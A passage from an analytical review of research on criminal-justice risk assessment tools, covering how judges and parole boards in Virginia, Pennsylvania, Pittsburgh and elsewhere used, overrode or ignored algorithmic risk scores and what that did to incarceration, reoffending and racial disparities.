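Virginia designed its sex offender risk tool to permit longer sentences for the most dangerous offenders, and people just above its lowest cutoff received sentences about 34 percent longer than those just below it. But after the state adopted the tool, the average sentence for people convicted of rape fell by about 24 percent, and the share who went to jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points. Judges must have reduced sentences for people with low scores by more than they increased them for people with high scores.

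Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low risk score protects a lenient judge from blame, an explanation that several judges offered them. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendations protected judges in the same way. Lenient judges can lose their jobs. In 2016 Aaron Persky, a California judge, sentenced a Stanford student to six months in jail for sexual assault, and voters later removed him from office. Virginia's judges don't face elections, but they need the legislature to reappoint them every eight years. In a 2018 report for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Doleac argue that incentives to look tough on crime have undermined reforms in both Virginia and Kentucky.

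Judges might instead have learned from the tool that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac find this less convincing because the tool ranks offenders without giving probabilities. But a judge could still learn something from a low rank, and the data can't rule out that judges reacted more strongly to reassuring news than to alarming news.

Sentences for sexual assault, a separate offense, moved in the opposite direction. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, attribute the difference to the sentencing rules. For rape, a high score raised only the top of the guidelines range. For sexual assault, the new rules also raised the bottom, so a lenient judge was more likely to sentence below the range and have to explain why. This fits the idea that judges respond to how a decision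 will affect them personally as well as to information about risk.

Fear of blame could also explain why the nonviolent tool didn't reduce incarceration. A judge who diverts someone is safer from blame if the box is checked, but more exposed than before the tool existed if it is empty. For a sex offender, empty boxes instead favor leniency. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, Virginia changed the default in both groups of cases. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Stevenson and Doleac also couldn't check whether the shorter sentences for rape led to more crime, because most sex offenders were still locked up during the period the data covered.

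### Forecasts for Pennsylvania's parole board

The results from Pennsylvania's parole board are more encouraging. The state reviewed its parole system after two parolees shot and killed police officers in 2008, and the criminologist Richard Berk then developed a forecasting system for the board. It predicted whether each prisoner would be arrested for a violent crime, for a nonviolent crime, or not at all, and it rated the reliability of each forecast as low, medium or high. In *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*, Berk (2017) concluded that the forecasts had led to fewer arrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes.

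In a 2016 working paper on the same study, Berk reports that 58 percent of the people released after their first parole hearing were arrested within two years. He projects that the figure would have been about 27 percent if the board had released only people with a forecast of no arrest, but this would have meant releasing far fewer people.

Berk used delays in introducing the forecasts to test whether they changed decisions. Some forecasts reached the board in time for the hearing and others didn't, seemingly by accident. The two groups of prisoners were similar in most respects, but 54 percent of those whose forecasts arrived in time were serving sentences for violent crimes, compared with 34 percent of the others. The board had given violent cases priority, according to *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink 2016). Berk therefore analyzed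 violent and nonviolent cases separately.

Among prisoners at their first hearing, the board released 62 percent without forecasts and 58 percent with them. Berk found that its decisions mostly followed the same pattern as before, probably because the board already had several risk tools and much of the same information. But his figures show one sizable difference, in the release rates for prisoners with high-reliability forecasts who were serving time for nonviolent crimes.

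| Forecast | Board did not have the forecast | Board had the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest for a violent crime | 54% | 39% |
| Arrest for a nonviolent crime | 51% | 52% |
| No arrest | 70% | 73% |

The board seems to have responded most when the forecast predicted violence from someone whose current offense was nonviolent. One might have expected a skeptical board to ignore such a forecast. Berk doesn't report how many people were in each group, so the difference could be partly luck. Still, it is mild evidence against the idea that decision-makers resist surprising predictions.

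Berk also argues that the forecasts changed many individual decisions. He built a statistical model of how the board decided when it had forecasts, then applied it to prisoners whose forecasts had arrived too late. He estimated that, with forecasts, the board would have denied parole to 17 percent of the prisoners it had released and released 48 percent of those it had denied.

These figures are not good evidence of a change. They imply different decisions in about 29 percent of cases, but the model was wrong about the board's actual decisions roughly 30 percent of the time, so it could have produced that many apparent reversals even if the forecasts had changed nothing. The model predicted release for about 70 percent of these prisoners, while the board released only 58 percent when it had forecasts. The model's tendency to predict release probably explains why most of the reversals favored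 the prisoner. Berk warns readers not to take the numbers literally.

### Whether the forecasts reduced arrests

The main claim, that arrests fell, comes from comparing 10,381 people released before and after the forecasts became routine. Berk allowed for a steady trend over time and looked for a sudden drop at the changeover. Compared with no arrest, the odds of a nonviolent arrest under supervision fell to 0.81 times their earlier level, and the odds of a violent arrest fell to 0.66 times their earlier level.

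His results imply that the share of parolees arrested fell from about 35 to 30 percent, or by roughly a seventh. That would be a substantial benefit for a tool that left the final decision to the board, but it is surprisingly large given how little the board's decisions seem to have changed. Suppose the board used to release 62 of every 100 prisoners, about 22 of whom were arrested, and now releases 58. If all four of the people it no longer releases would have been arrested, about 18 of the 58 will be, or 31 percent. No board can choose the extra refusals that accurately, so to get near 30 percent it must also have made many swaps, releasing safer people and holding riskier ones. The evidence for those swaps comes mainly from the unreliable model.

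Berk acknowledges that the reductions might look too good to be true. He points out that the figures on decisions come from the introductory period, while the figures on arrests cover a longer period, so the board may have learned to use the forecasts better over time. Parole supervision or prison programs may also have changed. Berk knew of no such change but couldn't rule one out.

Berk's method is also less secure than the regression discontinuity in Virginia. The forecasts arrived gradually between July and December 2012, so there was no sharp start date. Berk tried four different dates in late 2012 and early 2013 and got similar results, which suggests that the choice of date mattered little but doesn't rule out the influence of other changes around the same time. When he allowed for more complicated trends, the estimated effects stayed about the same size but became much less certain.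 He had also built the forecasting system, so an independent evaluation would be more convincing.

The study makes a decision gain at parole plausible but doesn't establish one. Other evidence suggests that parole boards could improve. Laqueur and Copus (2024) used an algorithm to evaluate parole decisions in New York and concluded that the state was keeping many low-risk people in prison past their minimum sentences. This is evidence only of a predictive gain, like the simulations of New York bail, because the board hadn't seen the algorithm's predictions.

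### What the pooled studies add

*Impact of risk assessment instruments on rates of pretrial detention, postconviction placements, and release* (Viljoen, Jonnson and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 studies of tools used in bail, sentencing and release decisions. After agencies adopted tools, the odds of detention or incarceration were 0.63 times what they had been without them, and the odds of reoffending were 0.85 times. If half of defendants would otherwise have been locked up, the first ratio implies a fall to about 39 percent. If 40 percent would otherwise have reoffended, the second implies a fall to about 36 percent.

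Those results look better than Virginia's, because incarceration and reoffending both fell. But neither reduction remained statistically significant after Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias. They describe much of the research as poor in quality and the findings as inconsistent. Pooling the studies also can't separate a tool's effect from the effects of reforms introduced with it.

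Lawson and colleagues (2024), in *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments*, reviewed research on whether the tools have worse effects on some racial or ethnic groups. UMass Chan Medical School's *Bringing Data to the Debate on Risk Assessments*, a policy brief on this research, counts 21 articles, of which 18 found no disparate impact. The brief cites this as support for using the tools, particularly at the pretrial stage. But only five of those 18 articles received a strong rating for quality, and many of the 21 didn't report how large the racial gap was before the tool was introduced, so they can't show whether the tool widened it. Stevenson and Doleac's much better study of Virginia found no statewide racial effect, but it couldn't rule out a 12 percent increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to those of white defendants.

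## Whether judges are right when they override the tool

New York City's pretrial tool estimates how likely a defendant is to return to court. According to Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025), from 2021 to 2023 it recommended release on a simple promise to return for 79 percent of people charged with violent felonies. Judges released only 25 percent of them that way. For misdemeanors, the two figures were much closer, at 92 and 78 percent.

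The judges may have misjudged the risk. APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024* summarizes a study of New York State cases from 2022, in which the share of people who missed court was 10 percentage points lower among those charged with violent felonies than among those charged with misdemeanors. But the judges may have known this and still wanted to release fewer people accused of violence, perhaps because they feared new violence, which this tool doesn't predict.

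A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more or fewer people than it recommends, or because she thinks it has ranked the wrong people as risky. Only a disagreement about the ranking can make her more or less accurate than the tool. A high override rate therefore doesn't show that judges are wrong, or even that they doubt the predictions.

### Comparing judges with the tool at the same release rate

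Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) separate how strict a judge is from how well the judge predicts misconduct. They compare the misconduct rate among the people a judge released with the rate expected if the same share of defendants had been released in order of the tool's scores, lowest first. If the judge is only stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers, the two rates will be equal.

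Here is an invented example, in which the tool recommends release for 85 percent of defendants.

| Judge | Share released | Misconduct among those released | Tool's misconduct rate at the same release rate | Cost of the judge's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 12% | 12% | 0 points |
| B | 80% | 16% | 13% | 3 points |
| C | 90% | 13% | 14% | −1 point |

Judge A detains at least 15 of every 100 defendants against the tool's recommendation. She follows its ranking of risk but uses a lower cutoff for detention, so her overrides don't make her less accurate. Judge B releases some people the tool ranks as risky and detains safer ones instead, which increases misconduct. Judge C also disagrees with the ranking, but she is right often enough to do better than the tool. Judge A would look like the best of the three if we compared only their misconduct rates.

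### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

The fourth column is the hard part because of the selective labels problem, since the tool would release some people whom judges detained.

Judge B releases 80 percent of defendants. At that rate, the tool would release the 80 percent with the lowest scores, so the researchers need the misconduct rate if everyone in that group were released. No judge releases the whole group, but some come close. Suppose that when judges release 80 percent of the group, 12 percent of those released commit misconduct, and that when judges release 90 percent, 12.5 percent do. Extending the line to a 100 percent release rate gives 13 percent, the figure in the table. The researchers repeat this for other score cutoffs to get the tool's misconduct rate at every release rate they need.

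The method relies on cases being assigned to judges quasi-randomly. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, this happened because judges rotated through the shifts of a court that operated around the clock.

The line has to be extended only a short way here, which matters a great deal. The judges' release rates ranged from just above 70 percent to more than 95 percent, and at most of the lower scores, at least one judge released everybody.

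### How the judges did

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. On average, misconduct rates among defendants released by judges were 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher than they would have been if the tool had made the decisions at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues report this estimate in their 2022 draft and 2023 working paper. In the abstract of the published article, they instead report that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it and 10 percent did better.

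The 90 percent figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. It is also an estimate for the group as a whole. Some judges had only a hundred or so cases, so the researchers can't reliably identify which judges are in the successful tenth.

The main result holds up well under other assumptions. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the worst about the tool's performance on everyone beyond that point, 87 percent of judges still did worse than the tool. The result also doesn't depend on a sophisticated algorithm. The city's tool adds up points, and a modern learning algorithm would have cut misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

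A more startling claim is that 69 percent of the judges did worse than they would have done by releasing people at random. It is based on the finding that misconduct among released defendants was about the same however strict the judge was. If strict judges had been detaining the riskiest defendants, the people they released should have behaved better than the people lenient judges released.

This claim is much less secure than the comparison with the tool. The share of judges who did worse than random rises to 92 percent if the researchers draw the line more flexibly, and falls to 41 percent if they don't adjust for the time of the hearing. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that releasing everyone would have produced a rate of 14.7 percent. That would imply, strangely, that only about 9 percent of the detained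 defendants would have committed misconduct, a lower rate than among those released. But the 14.7 percent has a margin of error of about two points, so the rate for detained defendants could be as high as about 20 percent. It seems more likely that the judges' choices were only slightly better than chance than that they systematically detained the lower-risk defendants.

These results conflict with the Dane County trial, where following the tool alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's. The studies involve different tools and courts and measure success differently. The Dane County comparison kept the county's strict cutoffs, while this one assumes the tool releases as many people as the judge did.

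### Which recommendations judges rejected

Judges in this city overrode 54 percent of recommendations to detain and 12 percent of recommendations to release. Because the tool recommended release far more often, judges overrode it toward detention more often than toward release.

| Tool's recommendation | What happened | Cases | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain | Released | 3,142 | 29% |
| Detain | Detained | 2,721 | Unknown |
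| Release | Detained | 3,784 | Unknown |
| Release | Released | 28,208 | 14% |

At first sight, this fits the hypothesis that judges resist a tool where it would help most. In the New York simulations, most of the gain came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and here judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain such people. The people they released against the tool's advice were about twice as likely to commit misconduct as those they released in agreement with it. If judges had released low-scoring people with a 14 percent misconduct rate in place of those 3,142 people, misconduct among released defendants would have been about 1.5 percentage points lower, a large part of the 2.4-point gap.

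But each of those swaps involves two overrides, because the court can release someone with a low score instead only if he is in jail. The judges' rejections of lenient advice were as much a part of the problem as their rejections of harsh advice.

Many of the lenient overrides may also have been unintentional. Angelova and colleagues count a defendant as released if he got out at any point before his case ended, including by paying bail. In 82 percent of the releases that went against a recommendation to detain, the judge had set money bail. Some of those judges may have agreed with the tool and set an amount they expected to keep the defendant in jail, but misjudged what he could afford. Such a mistake is little evidence of whether the judge trusted the score. Similarly, some of the people detained against the tool's advice were in jail because they hadn't paid bail.

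It is also hard to tell good judges from bad ones by how often they override the tool. The judges who did well compared with the tool overrode it about as often as the others and released nearly the same share of people at every score. They differed from the others in which people they released among those with the same score.

### The cost of discretion and the benefit of access

All 62 judges had the tool's scores and recommendations, so the study compares how judges did with the tool to how the tool would have done alone. It doesn't include any judges who worked without a tool.

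Suppose 16 percent of the defendants these judges released after seeing the scores committed misconduct, and the tool alone would have achieved 13.6 percent. The study would find that overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 points, regardless of what the rate would have been had the judges not seen the scores. If it would have been 20 percent at the same release rate, showing judges the scores lowered it by 4 points. If it would have been 16 percent, showing them the scores made no difference to the rate.

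The drop in release rates at the tool's cutoff for detention shows that the recommendations influenced these judges, but not whether or by how much the judges' accuracy improved. The result is evidence that these judges usually made the tool's predictions worse after seeing them, but it isn't evidence that risk tools fail to help judges.

### Whether the judges were pursuing something else

A judge may rank defendants differently from the tool because she has goals that its predictions leave out, not because she predicts badly. This is less of a concern in the city's bail decisions than in sentencing, because the legal standard for bail is narrow, but judges don't always follow it.

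The judges may have cared more about some kinds of misconduct than others. The tool's ranking in the study comes from its new-arrest score, and more than four-fifths of the misconduct involved a new arrest. A judge who worried mainly about violence might have accepted additional minor arrests to prevent serious ones. The researchers repeated the analysis using other outcome measures.

| Outcome | Judges who did worse than the tool | Judges who did worse than random release |
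|---|---|---|
| Any misconduct | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |

Judges did worst on violent arrests, so concern about violence doesn't justify their overrides. They did best on missed court dates, the outcome with the most reliable records, where only a fifth of them were worse than random. Even there, about three-quarters did worse than a score that wasn't built to predict missed dates. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society barely changed the main result, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the tool.

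The less accurate judges don't seem to have accepted more misconduct in order to treat racial groups more equally. The researchers estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the tool would have produced, and these tended to be the more accurate judges.

Finally, leniency toward certain defendants, such as the young, does not seem to explain the results. If it did, judges should do about as well as the tool among young defendants alone, or older ones alone. But most judges did worse than the tool within every group the researchers examined, by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. The share of judges who did worse was lowest, at 74 percent, among defendants with more than 12 years of schooling.

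Like Rambachan's test for prediction mistakes, these checks are limited because they cover only aims that follow recorded categories. Judges may also feel sympathy for unrecorded reasons, such as a defendant having small children. Such sympathy is unlikely to explain the whole gap, particularly for violent arrests, but it could explain some of it.

There is also direct evidence that the judges considered things other than the risk of misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, examined bail judges running for reelection in competitive partisan races. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct hardly changed. Soon after the election, the judges returned to their usual behavior.

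The defendants' risk had not changed with the calendar, so the judges were presumably protecting themselves, much as McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts. This behavior can also look like poor prediction. A judge who agrees with the tool's ranking every week, but is stricter in some weeks than in others, will over a year release some people with higher scores than people she detains. For the defendant that is a real inaccuracy, but better information about risk wouldn't fix it.

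### What the better judges did differently

To look for causes, Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who had at least a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the tool, the lower-performing group, from everyone else, the higher-performing group. The lower-performing judges had misconduct rates 3.5 points above the tool's on average, and the higher-performing judges had rates 1.5 points below the tool's.

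The difference wasn't just luck. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge who looked one point worse than the tool in the first half was about 0.7 points worse in the second. But it was hard to tell from a judge's biography which group she would be in. Experience, sex, race, party, a law degree and time as a prosecutor made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the higher-performing group, but with so many characteristics tested among only 62 judges, one could easily stand out by chance.

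The higher-performing and lower-performing judges used the recorded facts in almost the same way. The researchers built algorithms that imitated each group using only those facts, as Kleinberg and colleagues had done in New York. The two imitations had nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the tool's. The higher-performing judges did better than their imitation and the lower-performing judges did worse than theirs, so the difference between the groups came from something outside the tool's data.

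The researchers conclude that the better judges had useful private information, or at least used it well. The method itself produces some of this pattern, because the researchers grouped the judges by how well they had done. If both groups treat the recorded facts alike, the group with better results must do better than its imitation. The evidence on what each group reacted to is more informative.

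Judges in this court based their decisions largely on a written report, so the researchers could see most of what the judges saw. The table compares people with the same score and the same recorded facts, and shows how much each further detail changed their chance of release.

| Detail in the report that the tool ignores | Higher-performing judges | Lower-performing judges |
|---|---|---|
| Address in another state | −3 points | −9 points |
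| No telephone number | −6 points | −10 points |
| Charge of violence against an adult | −4 points | −2 points |
| Aggravating factor noted by an officer | 0 points | +2 points |

An out-of-state address and a missing telephone number did little to predict misconduct, but the lower-performing judges held them against defendants more than the other judges did. They also gave too little weight to violent charges and aggravating factors, which did predict misconduct. These differences are small, and the one for telephone numbers could be due to chance. When all the details in the report were added to the model imitating the lower-performing judges, it could explain 1.0 points of their 3.5-point shortfall, up from 0.7. The researchers could find no pattern in the paperwork that explained the rest.

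Some of the overriding may have come from events that had nothing to do with the defendant. The researchers found that after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another very serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates for other people fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, then recovered. Such cases are rare, and usually a different judge had released the person, so a judge should learn almost nothing from them about the next defendant.

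The extra detentions were mainly of people the tool had recommended for release. Non-white defendants' chance of release dropped by 10 percentage points, while white defendants' chance barely changed. Misconduct among the people released didn't measurably fall, though it should have if the judges had become better at spotting danger. This is good evidence that the judges overreacted, and it shows one way judges can reject a tool's advice without having any opinion of the tool.

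The reaction appeared only among the lower-performing judges, whose release rates fell by 5.6 percentage points. Their difference from the higher-performing judges fits the idea that better judges are better at ignoring noise, but it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

The groups also set different conditions. Lower-performing judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same risk score, and they did especially badly when they set it. The report contained nothing about a defendant's finances, so they had to guess what he could pay. Higher-performing judges more often ordered supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the higher-performing ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and less to race and sex.

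This suggests another explanation for their success. The comparison treats every release as the same, but if drug treatment keeps someone out of trouble, the judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at predicting. She would deserve credit for a good decision, but ranking defendants couldn't produce the same benefit. It is uncertain how much these conditions help. In studies by MDRC that APPR summarizes, closer supervision worked no better than lighter supervision, and electronic or sobriety monitoring didn't make people more likely to appear in court or avoid arrest.

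### Judges who follow the tool more often

A study from the research organization RAND, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), takes a simpler approach. It compares judges who usually follow the tool's recommendations with judges who usually don't, using cases from Pittsburgh Municipal Court between 2017 and 2019.

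The two studies may cover the same court. Angelova and colleagues don't name their city, but their data begin in October 2016, the month in which Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, says it introduced an updated risk tool (Allegheny County 2020). APPR's *The Positive Impact of Public Defenders* describes Allegheny County judges who decide from the tool's report before the defendant's hearing, as the judges in the unnamed city did. If the studies share a court, they also share many cases, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they came from different places.

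The judges varied widely in how often they followed the tool. When it recommended release, 15 percent of them followed it less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent of the time. Judges who departed from the advice often did so because they gave more weight than the tool did to the defendant's record and the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and district predicted some of the variation, but the researchers could not explain half of it with anything they observed.

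Judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least. Reoffending did not differ between the defendants assigned to these two groups of judges.

"Released" probably has a narrow meaning in the RAND figure. In Angelova and colleagues' data, even the strictest judges released about 70 percent of defendants, so no judge could have released three times as many. That 70 percent includes people who got out by paying bail. According to APPR, judges in Allegheny County set money bail in about half of cases, although the tool never recommends it. If the RAND figure counts only releases without money bail, the two sets of results are consistent. The equal reoffending would also be less surprising, because many of the stricter judges' defendants would have been released too, after paying bail.

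### Whether following the tool makes the difference

Pittsburgh's court assigned cases to judges at random, so the groups of judges saw similar defendants. Comparing the groups is therefore a fair test of how being assigned a judge from one group rather than the other affects a defendant. It is a much weaker test of the tool's effect, because judges were not randomly assigned to follow it.

Judges who agree with recommendations to release people may simply be lenient. CBS News' *Reviewing the arraignment decisions of Allegheny County district judges* reports on local judges who campaigned on ending cash bail. The decisions of a judge with that view would match most of the tool's recommendations even if the judge never read them, much as Philadelphia judges' decisions often matched guidelines they had never seen.

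The findings on race are ambiguous in the same way. Anwar and colleagues report that racial disparities in detention shrink as judges follow the tool more. Following the tool could keep judges from treating similar people differently. That would fit the evidence from Kentucky that judges overrode lenient advice more often for Black defendants. But the disparities could also shrink simply because judges who follow the tool more detain fewer people, if that is the case. If a strict judge detains 40 percent of Black defendants and 30 percent of white ones, and a lenient judge detains half as many of each, the gap falls from 10 points to 5 even though the lenient judge is no more even-handed.

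Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges who seldom follow the tool's recommendations followed them more often, the court could release more people and reduce racial disparities with no effect on public safety. This may be true whatever the other judges' reasons for leniency. Those judges released many more people with similar records, and reoffending was no higher, so the strict judges could probably release more of the people the tool recommends for release without much risk. But showing the strict judges the recommendation again, or more prominently, might not persuade them, since they had been reading the tool's reports all along.

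## What judges say about the tools and when they distrust them

Court records can't show why Pittsburgh's strict judges rejected so much of the tool's advice. Other researchers have surveyed and interviewed judges about risk tools. Most of the judges who took part accepted that risk predictions have a place in court. They doubted particular scores, especially when a score didn't seem to fit the charge, and questioned whether they needed a given tool at all.

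### Support in principle, uneven use in practice

In *Judging Risk*, Brandon Garrett and John Monahan report a survey of Virginia's circuit court judges, who hear the state's felony cases. They mailed it to all 161 judges in the winter of 2017–18, and 85 (53 percent) replied. About eight in ten judges thought that a sentence for a drug or property offense should depend partly on the risk that the offender will commit another crime, and about as many were familiar with the state's tool for nonviolent offenders. Half relied equally on the tool and their own experience, and a third relied mainly on experience. One judge paid the worksheets very little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics."

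Garrett and Monahan also analyzed sentencing records for the 8,443 people eligible for the tool in the 2016 fiscal year.

| Score on the tool | People | Received an alternative sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Below the cutoff (low risk) | 3,396 | 42% |
| Above the cutoff | about 4,020 | 23% |
| No score on file | about 1,030 | 40% |

Nearly half of the people who received an alternative still spent time in jail, though for a year at most. Judges gave alternatives to a third of eligible people, more than the quarter that Virginia had originally hoped to divert. But among recipients with a score on file, 40 percent were above the cutoff, meaning the tool had not recommended them for an alternative.

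Judges also differed widely. A low-risk offender's chance of an alternative ranged from 22 to 67 percent across the state's 31 circuits, and from 7 to 85 percent across judges. For offenders above the cutoff, it ranged from 0 to 60 percent across judges. These ranges overstate how much judges disagree about the tool, because some of the extreme figures may come from judges with few cases, and courts see different offenders.

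Many refusals may have had little to do with distrust. Seven in ten judges in the survey rated the local alternatives to prison as less than adequate, and three-quarters said they would sentence differently if more were available. One judge described a 13-week wait for a first mental health interview. A judge in that position can believe that a defendant is low-risk and still have nowhere to send him. *Judicial Appraisals of Risk Assessment in Sentencing* also reports complaints about inadequate alternatives. Other judges didn't know much about the tool. *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019), a study of low-level sentencing in Virginia, found that some judges embraced it while others didn't know what it did or what evidence supported it.

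### A tool that almost nobody used

Pennsylvania's judges went further and ignored their sentencing tool almost completely. The state introduced it in July 2020 after a decade of development, which *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing* (2025) traces through public hearings and reports. The tool predicts whether someone will be convicted again within three years of release by adding up points for facts such as age, sex and prior convictions, for a total between 0 and 18. People under 21 get five points, and people over 49 get none.

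Judges never see the total score. If it is low or high, a small box on the sentencing form contains the words "Additional Information", and if it is in between, the box contains "NA". "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a presentence report, a background study of the defendant usually prepared by probation staff. The reports were meant to help judges find good candidates for alternatives to prison. An earlier design showed the score and how it compared with other people's, but the state's sentencing commission removed both after years of public criticism, much of it about racial bias.

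For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) approached 86 judges and interviewed 15, in five counties. Only two regularly looked at the box, and neither could remember a case in which it had affected the decision to order a report. Five called the tool "useless" or "worthless". One refused to believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Another was attending an online training session for judges during the interview, and such divided attention may help explain why so few had learned about the tool.

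The judges who agreed to talk were probably more interested in risk tools than their colleagues, so the small sample and 17 percent response rate weaken the evidence about the whole state less than they normally would. Pruss discloses that she has campaigned against such technology, and she concludes that states should abolish these tools. The commission's own data still support her main finding, because they showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

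Her explanation is that the judges ignored the tool because it was meant to change their habits in ordering reports, and they were happy with those habits. Most of them wanted more data, and a small majority supported risk tools at some stage of a criminal case, so they don't fit the common view among psychologists that people reject algorithms because they lack confidence in them. Some judges always ordered reports after a trial, some did so only in serious cases, and some almost never did. In several counties the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant, while in others they already included a more detailed risk assessment.

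In the gain formula, c was close to zero in every kind of case. Pennsylvania therefore lost whatever benefit the tool could have had, even though judges were no more skeptical in the cases where it was most useful. The result is also weak evidence about tools like the PSA, because a judge who sees only "Additional Information" can't tell whether the defendant is unusually safe or unusually dangerous.

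### Scores that save time or share the blame

Bail judges have less time and find a quick score more useful. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges, 44 percent of those assigned to pretrial hearings in four large urban counties, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the counties. He found that judges used the scores when it suited them, rather than adopting or rejecting them wholesale.

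One judge, whom Esthappan calls Brown, liked to find out why a score was high before deciding whether he agreed with it. When he was in a hurry, he opened the file and went straight to the score. That could be sensible, because a judge who hasn't read the file has little information of his own to add, so following the score is less likely to replace a good decision with a worse one. But he might miss something important in the file, such as a threat to a witness.

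Judges also used scores to share responsibility. Judge Hall described telling a victim who wanted the defendant locked up that a risk assessment guided the court. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges often began by announcing that a statistically validated assessment would guide their decisions. When they wanted to depart from it, they said "despite" the score and gave a brief reason.

Esthappan concludes that judges use scores strategically to justify punitive decisions. He has good evidence that they use scores selectively, but weaker evidence that this makes them harsher. Judge Hall, for instance, used the score to defend leniency, much as Albright argues Kentucky's judges could. Esthappan acknowledges that he didn't systematically measure the effect on who was released.

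### Whether the reasons for distrust are good ones

The most promising reason for rejecting a score is that it leaves out something important. For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. In domestic violence cases, several judges wanted to see the police report, the victim's statement, any history of domestic violence, and a lethality assessment, which estimates the risk that an abuser will kill. If the victim was afraid, they would consider overriding the recommendation.

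Facts like these could lead to better decisions, and in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the more accurate judges responded more to violent charges. But judges may also want facts that were never much use, such as whether a defendant has a telephone number. Some judges in DeMichele and colleagues' study had previously used a tool that counted different factors, and they found it disorienting when familiar ones disappeared. Other facts are left out deliberately. One of Esthappan's judges complained that scores ignored juvenile records, which the PSA's rules forbid staff to use. A judge who considers those records anyway might predict better but also undo a choice about fairness.

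Judges may also distrust the information that the tools do use. Judge Williams, also in Esthappan's study, noted that some of her county's information came from defendants and might be wrong. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley 2024) gives judges some grounds for caution. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in pretrial systems, including 48 in Virginia, where the pretrial tool requires an interview in jail. Officers had to decide what counted as a job, for example, and some admitted adjusting the answers or the results. Jail staff sometimes reported that a defendant had refused an interview when nobody had properly offered him one, and a judge might hold the missing score against him. Checking the inputs should improve decisions, but few judges have time to do it in a five-minute hearing.

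About half of Pruss's judges objected to applying group statistics to an individual. One called it "cookie cutter justice". This is a weak objection to prediction. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with a certain score miss court, and the judge knows nothing else about the defendant. Deciding to treat him as an individual won't give her a better estimate than 30 percent, and her own hunch would also be based on people she has seen before. If she does know something else, her real objection is that the score leaves it out. Rejecting a score at a bail hearing simply because it comes from a group should therefore make decisions worse. The objection is stronger at sentencing, because a person's story affects how much blame he deserves, and recidivism scores don't measure blame.

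Judges disagreed about how the PSA affects racial disparities. Most of those DeMichele and colleagues interviewed thought it would reduce them or leave them unchanged, because it doesn't use race. One pointed out that her court used to consider people's jobs and community ties, which had counted against the poor and the homeless. Another objected that heavy policing gives men of color more convictions for the same behavior. If she is right, discounting some minor drug convictions could help her judge a defendant's true risk more accurately, even if she looked less accurate in data based on arrests. But judges as a group don't seem to override the tool in that direction. In Kentucky, they were more likely to reject a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black.

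Some judges think a score only repeats what they already know. Those who liked the PSA best told DeMichele and colleagues that it mostly confirmed their decisions, and recommended it for younger judges. Ignoring the score does no harm if a judge weighs the same facts as well as the formula does, but the New York simulations suggest that many judges don't. Believing that the score is redundant is therefore more likely to preserve a judge's mistakes than to prevent new ones. Pennsylvania's judges had a better case for calling their tool redundant, because it directed them to reports that often were.

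Wanting to keep control is a worse reason to distrust the tools, because it has nothing to do with whether a tool is right about a particular defendant. One Pennsylvania judge began the interview by saying that voters had chosen "a judge, not a robot". Nine of Pruss's 15 judges volunteered that judges don't like being told what to do, and all nine considered themselves exceptions. Seven thought their own sentencing was better than other judges'. Judges may be right to want discretion, since they need it to act on information the tool doesn't have. But more experienced judges don't seem to use it better. In Angelova and colleagues' study, experience made no clear difference to whether a judge did better than the tool.

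Virginia's survey shows how hard it is to tell whether judges are defending their discretion or just don't want more paperwork. Two-thirds of the judges opposed having to explain in writing why they had refused a low-risk person an alternative sentence, even though six in ten thought the requirement would lead to more alternative sentences. Some said the writing would slow down their courts.

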